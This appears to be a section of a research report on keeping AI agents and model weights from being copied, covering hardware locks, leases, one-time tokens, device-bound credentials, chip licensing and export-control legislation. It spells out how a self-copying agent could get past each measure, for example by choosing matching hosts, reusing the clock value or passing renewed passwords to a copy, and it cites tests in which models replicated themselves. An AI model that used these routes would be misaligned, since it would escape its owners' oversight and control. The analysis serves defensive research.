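Someone may be able to reproduce a chip's rounding without having the chip. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) presents software that imitates the multiplication units of four generations of NVIDIA data center chips, from the V100 to the B200. Its developers compared the imitation with the real chips on ten million random inputs and corrected it until every bit agreed. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* does the same for three AMD designs. The researchers wanted reliable scientific computing, not a way to break locks. Their software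 alone wouldn't produce the whole fingerprint, because the deviations also depend on the software that runs the model, as *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But the software that runs the model is usually public, so a determined thief could combine the two.

As a third fingerprint, Clifford and colleagues propose the start-up pattern of a chip's memory, with a fuzzy extractor to correct the bits that flip. This pattern could bind a model to one individual chip, and they rate guessing it as infeasible. For this they rely on Van Aubel and colleagues, who found a usable pattern only in an old graphics card.

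### Soft locks

Chips differ in how they can speed up a model. Some can skip weights that are zero, so a model runs faster on them if its developer has pruned it by setting its least important weights to zero. The share of weights that are zero is called the model's sparsity. Chips also support different number formats. In the comparison by Clifford and colleagues, NVIDIA's A100 could calculate with four-bit integers, but its successor, the H100, could not.

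A soft lock trains the model to work at one sparsity and fail at another. Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and here the loss is

L(f(x, p₁), y) + λ (ε − L(f(x, p₂), y))²

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is the correct answer. The model outputs f(x, p₁) when pruned to the approved sparsity and f(x, p₂) when pruned to the forbidden one. L measures how wrong an answer is, so the first term rewards correct answers at p₁. The second term is smallest when the error at p₂ equals the target ε, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

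Clifford and colleagues used λ = 1 and a target error of ε = 5. If a model starts with an error of 0.1 at the approved setting and 0.2 at the forbidden one, the loss is 0.1 + (5 − 0.2)², or 23.14. If training raises the forbidden error to 4.9 and leaves the approved error at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. Guessing evenly among ten categories gives an error of 2.3, so a target of 5 pushes the model to be confidently wrong at the forbidden setting.

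The same method works for number formats. The table compares locked models with ordinary ones after the same change. In the pruning tests, the approved version was the unpruned model.

| Model and task | Forbidden change | Locked model, before and after | Ordinary model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ten kinds of pictures | Prune 5 percent of weights | 89% → 22% | 93% → 93% |
| ResNet18, ten kinds of pictures | Prune 25 percent | 93% → 10% | 93% → 93% |
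| Vision transformer, 100 kinds of pictures | Prune 25 percent | 93% → 1% | 91% → 90% |
| BERT (an early language model), praise or criticism | Prune 25 percent | 93% → 50% | 92% → 92% |
| ResNet18, ten kinds of pictures | 32-bit to 8-bit floating point | 90% → 25% | 88% → 88% |
| ResNet18, ten kinds of pictures | 8-bit integers to 8-bit floating point | 47% → 41% | 88% → 88% |

The drops are large, and the last column shows that the lock causes them. The lock failed in the last row, where both formats have eight bits. With those formats, the two versions of the model are so similar that training couldn't damage one without damaging the other.

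The lock protects less than these pruning results suggest, because a thief whose chip has room for the full model can run it unpruned at full accuracy. The lock only prevents the thief from pruning the model to make it smaller and faster. That may deter somebody who wants to sell the stolen model cheaply to many customers, but not somebody who needs one working copy.

A thief can also repair the model by training it further. Models locked against 50 percent pruning regained most of their accuracy after about five epochs, or passes through the training data, although installing the lock had taken 25. The ResNet models locked at 5 or 25 percent didn't return to the accuracy of an unlocked model. Further training requires suitable data, but in some settings adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy without any data. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a similar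 weakness in locks that use a key. Adapting a locked model to a new task often breaks the lock, even unintentionally.

If the approved version itself depends on a special hardware feature, a thief can imitate that feature in software. Clifford and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, on an A6000 GPU. Imitating sparsity support reduced the speed at which the model read its prompts from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Imitating eight-bit integers reduced it from 3,505 to 1,865. The model slowed by a factor of about 1.9 in both cases, although a single multiplication of two large matrices slowed by a factor of 2.7 to 3.5.

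A twofold slowdown roughly doubles the cost of running the model, which matters to a business but hardly prevents use. The sparsity test also assumed that 99.5 percent of the weights were zero, far more than in any of the accuracy tests. The slowdown a lock would cause for a thief at ordinary sparsity is still unknown.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) uses "locking" to mean making an open-weight model expensive to retrain. Its method deliberately lets the model run on any hardware, so it doesn't hinder copying.

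### A secret key in the chip

Anyone with a chip of the same type can obtain the clock count. A manufacturer can instead put a secret key in the chip and train the model to depend on it. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) calls this a Hardware Protected Neural Network. Its developer can publish the weights because they work properly only on a device with the key.

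A network consists of many small units called neurons. Each adds up its inputs x, multiplied by weights a, and adds a constant b. In a protected neuron, a key bit K, either 0 or 1, decides whether the device reverses the sign of the sum:

z = (−1)^K × (a·x + b)

The neuron then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron whose key bit is 1 should output 3. Training produces weights that give a sum of −3, which the device turns into 3. On a device without the key, the sum stays at −3 and the neuron outputs 0. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy without the key fell by 73 to 80 percentage points, and that further training did not break the lock.

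Four years later, Li, Zhao and colleagues found a way to recover the key from a customer's licensed device without opening it (*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*). The attacker needs the published weights and permission to send inputs to the device. Because a protected neuron passes on only positive sums, the attacker can tell from the outputs whether the device reverses the sum's sign. The attack recovers the key one layer at a time, checking each layer's bits before moving to the next.

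It recovered every key bit in all twelve tests. The table shows the largest key for each network.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the right key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for handwritten digits | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet (a slightly larger one) | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 10 seconds |
| ResNet with 18 layers | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 21 minutes |
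| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 1.9 hours |

An attacker would hardly need the correct key for the two larger networks, because a random key works almost as well. Reversing 196 neurons makes little difference to networks with so many neurons. A lock for a large model must therefore protect far more neurons or more important ones.

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, used the second approach to lock four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights. A few neurons in such models produce unusually large values and have a disproportionate effect on the output. LLA finds these neurons in one layer, spreads their influence over many others, and shuffles the values in groups of 16. A small circuit in the chip uses the key to restore the order. The models were unusable without the key, while the 2020 method degraded them only slightly in most settings. With a 7,168-bit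 key, the lock added less than 0.1 percent to the calculations.

Li and colleagues then attacked their own lock. The best attack restored up to 86 percent of the protected neurons to their places when there were 256, and up to 38 percent when there were 8,192. Each attack had only two hours on one graphics card, far less than the theft of a valuable model would justify. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked part. The most serious practical obstacle is that the circuit has to be in the chip, so the lock can't be added to a graphics processor already on sale.

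In *Older and Wiser*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tie a model to authorized chips without designing a new chip. They deliberately age the circuits of the authorized chips, then train the model to fit the aged circuits. The model kept nearly all its accuracy on those chips but was about 10 percent accurate on others.

### Weights that fit only one machine

Ordinary digital chips are designed so that the same program gives nearly the same result on every one of them. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving up this consistency. He used the term "mortal computation" for a system whose weights are useful only on the particular piece of hardware that learned them. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that such a computation "dies with the hardware".

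The motive is to save energy. An analog chip can store a weight as the conductance of a tiny component (how easily current flows through it) and use the circuit's physics to multiply by it. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that using the physics directly makes such a chip more efficient, but also means that manufacturing differences affect every calculation. A network can learn to compensate for its chip's flaws, which makes it specialized for that chip.

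Suppose a network needs a weight of 2.00, and one component on its chip is 10 percent too strong. Training settles on 1.82, because 1.82 × 1.10 is about 2.00. On another chip, the corresponding component may be 5 percent too weak, so the same setting gives 1.73. With billions of such errors, the copied network works worse or not at all.

This would bind a model to one machine more tightly than a clock count does, without any key to steal. But the binding is a side effect, and nobody has designed it to resist an attacker. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), errors of this kind reduce a transferred network's accuracy, but a less accurate copy may still be useful. A copier who could measure both chips precisely might also correct for some of the differences. The original may itself deteriorate as its weights drift over time. The owner couldn't keep a working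 backup, so if Cedar were such a machine and burned out, the model would be lost.

Today's large language models run on digital chips, so mortal computation is still a research direction that the owner of an agent cannot yet buy.

### An agent that can choose its next host

An agent that wants to copy itself has two advantages over the thief Clifford and colleagues had in mind. It starts on an authorized chip, and it can examine a machine before moving there.

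The clock lock doesn't restrain an agent that can read the decrypted weights in Cedar's memory. If the agent can read only the encrypted file, it can look for a host with the same type of chip. Suppose 5 of the 100 machines within its reach have one. A random choice would fail 95 percent of the time, but the agent can identify the five because the operating system normally reports the name of the graphics processor. In a data center full of identical machines, the lock wouldn't rule out any of them. The agent could also copy the number 4b85a and use it in place of the measurement.

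A lock based on rounding errors fails in the same way, though the agent would also have to match the software, which it can do by copying it from Cedar along with the weights.

A soft lock is even less of an obstacle, because the agent can choose a host that runs the approved version or accept half the speed on one that doesn't. Retraining would take more time and data than copying files, but the agent would need to retrain only if no suitable machine were available.

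A secret key in the chip works better, provided the developer controls where those chips are. If they are all in the developer's own data centers, the agent can run only on machines that the developer can inspect and switch off. If customers also own such chips, the agent could run on any customer's machine, because published weights that depend on one key must run on all of them. An agent on a licensed machine may also have the weights and a device to query, which are what the 2024 attack needs. That attack has not been shown on a large language model, and LLA withstood its designers' attempts to break it better than the older lock did, so the key might remain secure for a while.

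An agent whose weights fit only one analog machine could not copy itself to another machine and run well there. It could still use its own answers to train a digital model elsewhere, though that takes much more computing than copying a file. It could also install a public model and give it the same instructions.

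## Noticing copies and withdrawing permission

A lock that fails to stop a copy may still reveal it. Detection is important when copies spread unnoticed, because an owner who learns of a second agent can revoke its passwords and start looking for the machine it runs on. The usual method is to require the agent to contact a server regularly, so a copy must also contact the server or stop working.

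### License servers and leases

Companies have used license servers since the late 1980s to count running programs. Suppose an office buys five licenses for a design program and installs it on twenty computers. The program requests one of the five licenses from the server when somebody opens it and returns the license when they close it. If all five are in use, a sixth person has to wait. The office can make as many copies as it likes, because the server limits only how many run at once.

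A computer that crashes never returns its license, so the server would eventually run out. A lease avoids this by lending the license for a fixed time, after which the program has to renew it. For an agent, the expiry also limits how long a copy can run without contacting the server.

Suppose the accounting firm's server grants 24-hour leases, and Alder gets one at 9:00 on Monday morning. At 9:05, somebody clones the machine with all its identifiers. The clone also has Alder's lease, so it can run until 9:00 on Tuesday without contacting the server. In Palisade's tests, an agent needed only 30 to 60 minutes to copy itself, so a chain of copies could grow long in a day, but every copy would carry the same lease and lose permission at 9:00 on Tuesday.

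A shorter lease gives a copy less time but makes the agent more dependent on the server. Alder should renew early. If it starts trying when half the lease is left, it can keep running through any outage shorter than half a lease.

| Lease | Longest a copy can run without contact | Outage the agent is sure to survive | Renewals by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 a day |
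| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 48 a day |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 a day |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 2 a week |

The firm can set different lease lengths for different tasks. It could use a one-hour lease for payments and a 24-hour lease for reading invoices, so that a short outage delays some payments but the office can keep working.

A lease is weak if the agent's own program enforces it by checking the clock, because the copier can set Birch's clock back or remove the check. It is better for a system outside the copier's control to enforce the expiry. For example, the server could issue a new password at each renewal that the bank accepts for only an hour, so changing Birch's clock would make no difference.

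Someone with lasting access to Alder could also make a new copy every day and never let any of the copies renew its lease, so the server would have no record of them. The lease should therefore be short compared with the time a copy needs to do serious damage, which may be minutes for an agent with a bank account.

### Renewal tokens that work once

If Alder and its clone both renew under the same name, the server may record only one agent that renews unusually often, but one-time tokens make the duplicate obvious.

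At enrollment, the server gives Alder a random number, T1, as a token. Alder presents T1 at 9:00 on Monday and receives its lease and a new token, T2. The server marks T1 as used. Five minutes later, somebody clones Alder, so both machines hold T2. At 9:00 that evening, Alder presents T2 and receives T3. A few seconds later, the clone, which runs the same program, also presents T2. The server refuses it and alerts the owner, because each token should be used only once. Many login systems replace their tokens this way to detect stolen ones.

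If the clone had renewed first, Alder's renewal would have set off the alarm. The server can't tell which is the original, so it should suspend both until a person has checked. If it suspended only the one that renewed later, a copier who renewed first would keep a working agent, and the firm's own agent would stop.

A lost reply can cause a false alarm. If the reply containing T3 never arrives, Alder tries again with T2 and looks like a duplicate. To prevent this, Alder can generate a random request number, save it and send it along with T2. If it has to try again, it sends the same request number, and the server repeats its earlier reply. The clone will have generated a different number, so the server can tell its request from a retry. Simply accepting T2 again until someone uses T3 would not work, because Alder and the clone could each present T2 and receive T3, then each present T3 and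 receive T4, and continue undetected indefinitely.

Restoring Alder from yesterday's backup also sets off the alarm, since the backup contains an old token. The server can't distinguish a restored backup from a copy, and only the owner knows whether the change was intentional.

One-time tokens do not reveal a copy that replaces the original. If somebody copies the agent to Birch and then shuts Alder down, only Birch presents T2, so no token repeats. The firm would probably notice that a workstation in its office was off, but it might not notice that a rented virtual machine had stopped, especially if the copy kept paying the invoices.

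An agent that copied itself on purpose could avoid the alarm without shutting anything down. The original would handle every renewal and send each new password to the copy. Requiring a signature from Alder's TPM at each renewal would stop a copy from replacing Alder, but it would not stop this kind of sharing, because Alder would still sign.

The firm can look for shared passwords by comparing the number of requests its office network equipment records with the number on the model provider's bill. If the equipment records 400 requests from Alder to the provider in one day and the bill lists 430, the other 30 came from somewhere else. The bill alone is unlikely to reveal a copy that makes so few requests, because Alder's own use may vary by more than 30 requests from day to day. The comparison works only if the agent can't edit the equipment's record, and it misses a copy that sends its requests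 through Alder.

### Credentials that stay with the machine

A service can refuse a copy if the agent's credentials work only with a key in the original hardware. Web browsers have recently begun to use this method for ordinary logins. After a user logs in, a website normally stores a session cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who steals the cookie can use the account without the password. According to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), no operating system can reliably prevent this theft with software alone.

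Device Bound Session Credentials, a method that Google designed with Microsoft, makes a stolen cookie nearly useless. At login, the browser has the computer's TPM create a pair of keys. The private key can't leave the computer, and the website stores the public one. The website then issues short-lived cookies, which only that computer can renew because the browser must prove each time that it still has access to the private key.

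Google made the method generally available in April 2026, in Chrome 146 on Windows, with a Mac version to follow. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives the version as Chrome 145. At the end of May, Google turned it on by default for customers of Workspace, its office software (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Each website still has to add support. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" during earlier trials but give no figures.

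An agent that works through a browser could use these credentials today on a site that supports them. But to protect privacy, the method sends the website no identifier of the machine, only proof that the browser has the same key as at login. If the agent's files contain the account's password, a copy on Birch can log in again and bind a new session to Birch's TPM. An administrator should therefore log in for the agent and keep the password away from it.

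Google is working on a way to bind a session to a key the website already trusts, which would close this gap. It is also considering keys stored in software for computers without secure hardware, but those would offer little protection against copying.

Most agents reach a bank or a model provider directly, without a browser, and identify themselves with a fixed string called an API key. The corresponding protection for these agents is attested workload identity (a "workload" is a running program). The agent's host sends an attestation to an identity server, which checks it against a list of enrolled machines and issues a certificate valid for perhaps an hour. The bank accepts this certificate instead of an API key. The agent also needs a private key to use the certificate. This key should stay in the TPM, because someone who copied both could use them until the certificate expired.

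The components for this exist, including an open standard called SPIFFE. How companies should apply them to agents is less settled, and NIST was still asking for comments on the question in 2026.

If the firm uses such credentials, an invoice agent copied to Birch keeps all its files but gets an error when it contacts the model provider or the bank. The firm can also withdraw permission from Alder if the agent there misbehaves.

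These measures restrain an agent only as far as it depends on other people's servers. An agent that calls a remote model stops working. One that runs open weights on its own machine but needs the firm's bank account can keep running, but it can't pay anyone. One that runs open weights and needs no account is unaffected. An agent may reduce its dependence by replacing a remote model with an open-weight one, or it may try to open its own account, which at a bank would mean passing an identity check.

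### Licenses that the chip enforces

A processor that stops working without a license would stop any language model running on it, even one whose makers never applied a lock. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for this, called offline licensing. Offline licensing is mainly meant to keep smuggled chips from working and to let a regulator prevent the training of dangerous models.

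Each license is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains a chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts, it looks for a license with its own ID, a valid signature and a higher number than any license it has already used. If it finds one, it records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally until the meter counts down to zero. It then stops and looks for the next license. The chip never has to be online, because its owner can request licenses by email and carry them to the machine on a memory stick.

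Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a data center graphics processor, it lasts 6.8 days.

The chip has to store the number of the last license it used. If the owner can overwrite that memory, restoring an old value lets the same license work again. To prevent this, the chip can record each license by burning fuses, which can't be repaired. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If it had 100 and burned one for each license, it would run out in less than two years with 6.8-day licenses. For the chip to work for five years, each license would have to cover at least 18 days, and the regulator would have to wait that much longer for a withdrawn permission to take effect. Alternatively, the chip can send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply.

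Owners could also stockpile licenses so their chips would keep running after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests the regulator require proof that a chip has used its old licenses before granting more.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which a license covers a set number of operations or memory transfers, and an unlicensed chip may slow down instead of stopping. Counting operations would reveal the extra work of an agent that has broken into a busy server, whereas a license measured in clock cycles may not run out noticeably faster, because clock cycles measure time.

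A more basic weakness of offline licensing against spreading agents is that the license belongs to the chip and covers whatever runs on it. An agent that breaks into a licensed server can run there like any other program. The regulator can stop the agent by withholding the chip's next license, but it has to know where the agent is, and everyone else using that chip loses access too.

A chip could be more selective only if it examined what it was running. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal for such chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and commit it to rules about what it will do. Countries could agree on the rules and later update them. In principle, one rule could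 be to run only approved programs, which would exclude an unapproved agent even on a licensed chip. That rule would require someone to decide which AI programs to approve.

### How far along the technology is

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chip maker could build a trial version of offline licensing in three months and a sturdier one in six, and could use a firmware update to add it to chips already sold. NVIDIA's public description of the H100 suggests that the chip has the necessary security features, but doesn't show how much protected memory is free. No chip maker appears to have released such an update.

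FlexHEGs are further off. Aarne and Petrie think early versions might reuse existing security chips, but they consider most commercial designs too weak for agreements between rival countries. The enclosure is the hardest part because engineers can't check a physical defense as rigorously as they can check software.

The closest thing in use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a program that reports where graphics processors are and how they are working. It can't switch them off, according to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, and installing it was originally optional. At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would become compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It covers more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now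 comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Congress is close to requiring something similar. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of AI chips to China. In March 2026, a House committee approved a version that would require exporters to use security mechanisms, which could include on-site audits, legal attestations (sworn statements) or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

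By November, the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the bill's chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final text. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

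The act would locate chips but not disable them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method of locating them, in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Relaying the signal can only add delay. The method shows that a chip has moved, but not that a program has been copied from one chip to another.

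Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a physicist in the House and one of the act's sponsors, was planning a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting. He now plans to propose in 2027 that every advanced processor verify a license before it goes online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). This proposal is much closer to offline licensing than the act is.

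The chip industry's trade association objected in March 2026 that the act's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course meet the requirements. It adds that NVIDIA did not answer questions about this. NVIDIA has made its own location software compulsory for some customers, which suggests that Foster is right about tracking, but this is little evidence either way about licensing, which requires the chip to stop working.

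### Surveillance, control and failure

Chip tracking has already caused a diplomatic problem. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over claims that it could track its chips and disable them remotely (Fortune, 2025). According to *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026), there is no widely documented case of a chip maker admitting that it disabled chips remotely over an export violation. But a foreign government might reasonably not want its hospitals or army to depend on chips that need regular approval from Washington.

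The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that an earlier version of the act could create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. That version would also have had officials study whether chips should contain mechanisms to check their workload, slow them down or switch them off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that location software is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, because the chip's owner controls the software, which can't affect the chip's work. This is a good answer for location software, but it doesn't help the case for licenses, which work only if somebody other than the owner can stop the chip.

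Petrie argues that occasional licenses intrude less on owners than giving a regulator remote access to their chips. He would also divide the power to issue licenses, for example by requiring signatures from two thirds of a group of regulators. This would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, and a thief would need several keys to forge a license. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They guess that doubling the protection might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

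Each added signature or processor can also fail. If regulators couldn't issue licenses for two weeks, a chip holding a single 6.8-day license would stop within the first week. Owners could keep three licenses in reserve, but then a regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous agent might have to wait almost a month. The accounting firm faces the same choice with its leases, but here a mistake could stop thousands of data centers at once.

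Existing chips are a separate difficulty because a firmware update can reach them only if their owners install it. Petrie proposes making the update a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips, but neither condition matters much to someone with smuggled chips. His firmware design is also open to physical attacks. He expects these to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, which is reassuring if the aim is to prevent the training of a very large model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes periodic authorization of chips to reduce the number of working smuggled ones, and likewise doesn't promise perfect security.

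A spreading agent may need only one unlicensed chip for each copy. Aarne and Petrie accept that their system would not cover small amounts of computing power. They think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt, since the most powerful models need far more than these cards provide. But one of the models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests was small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer.
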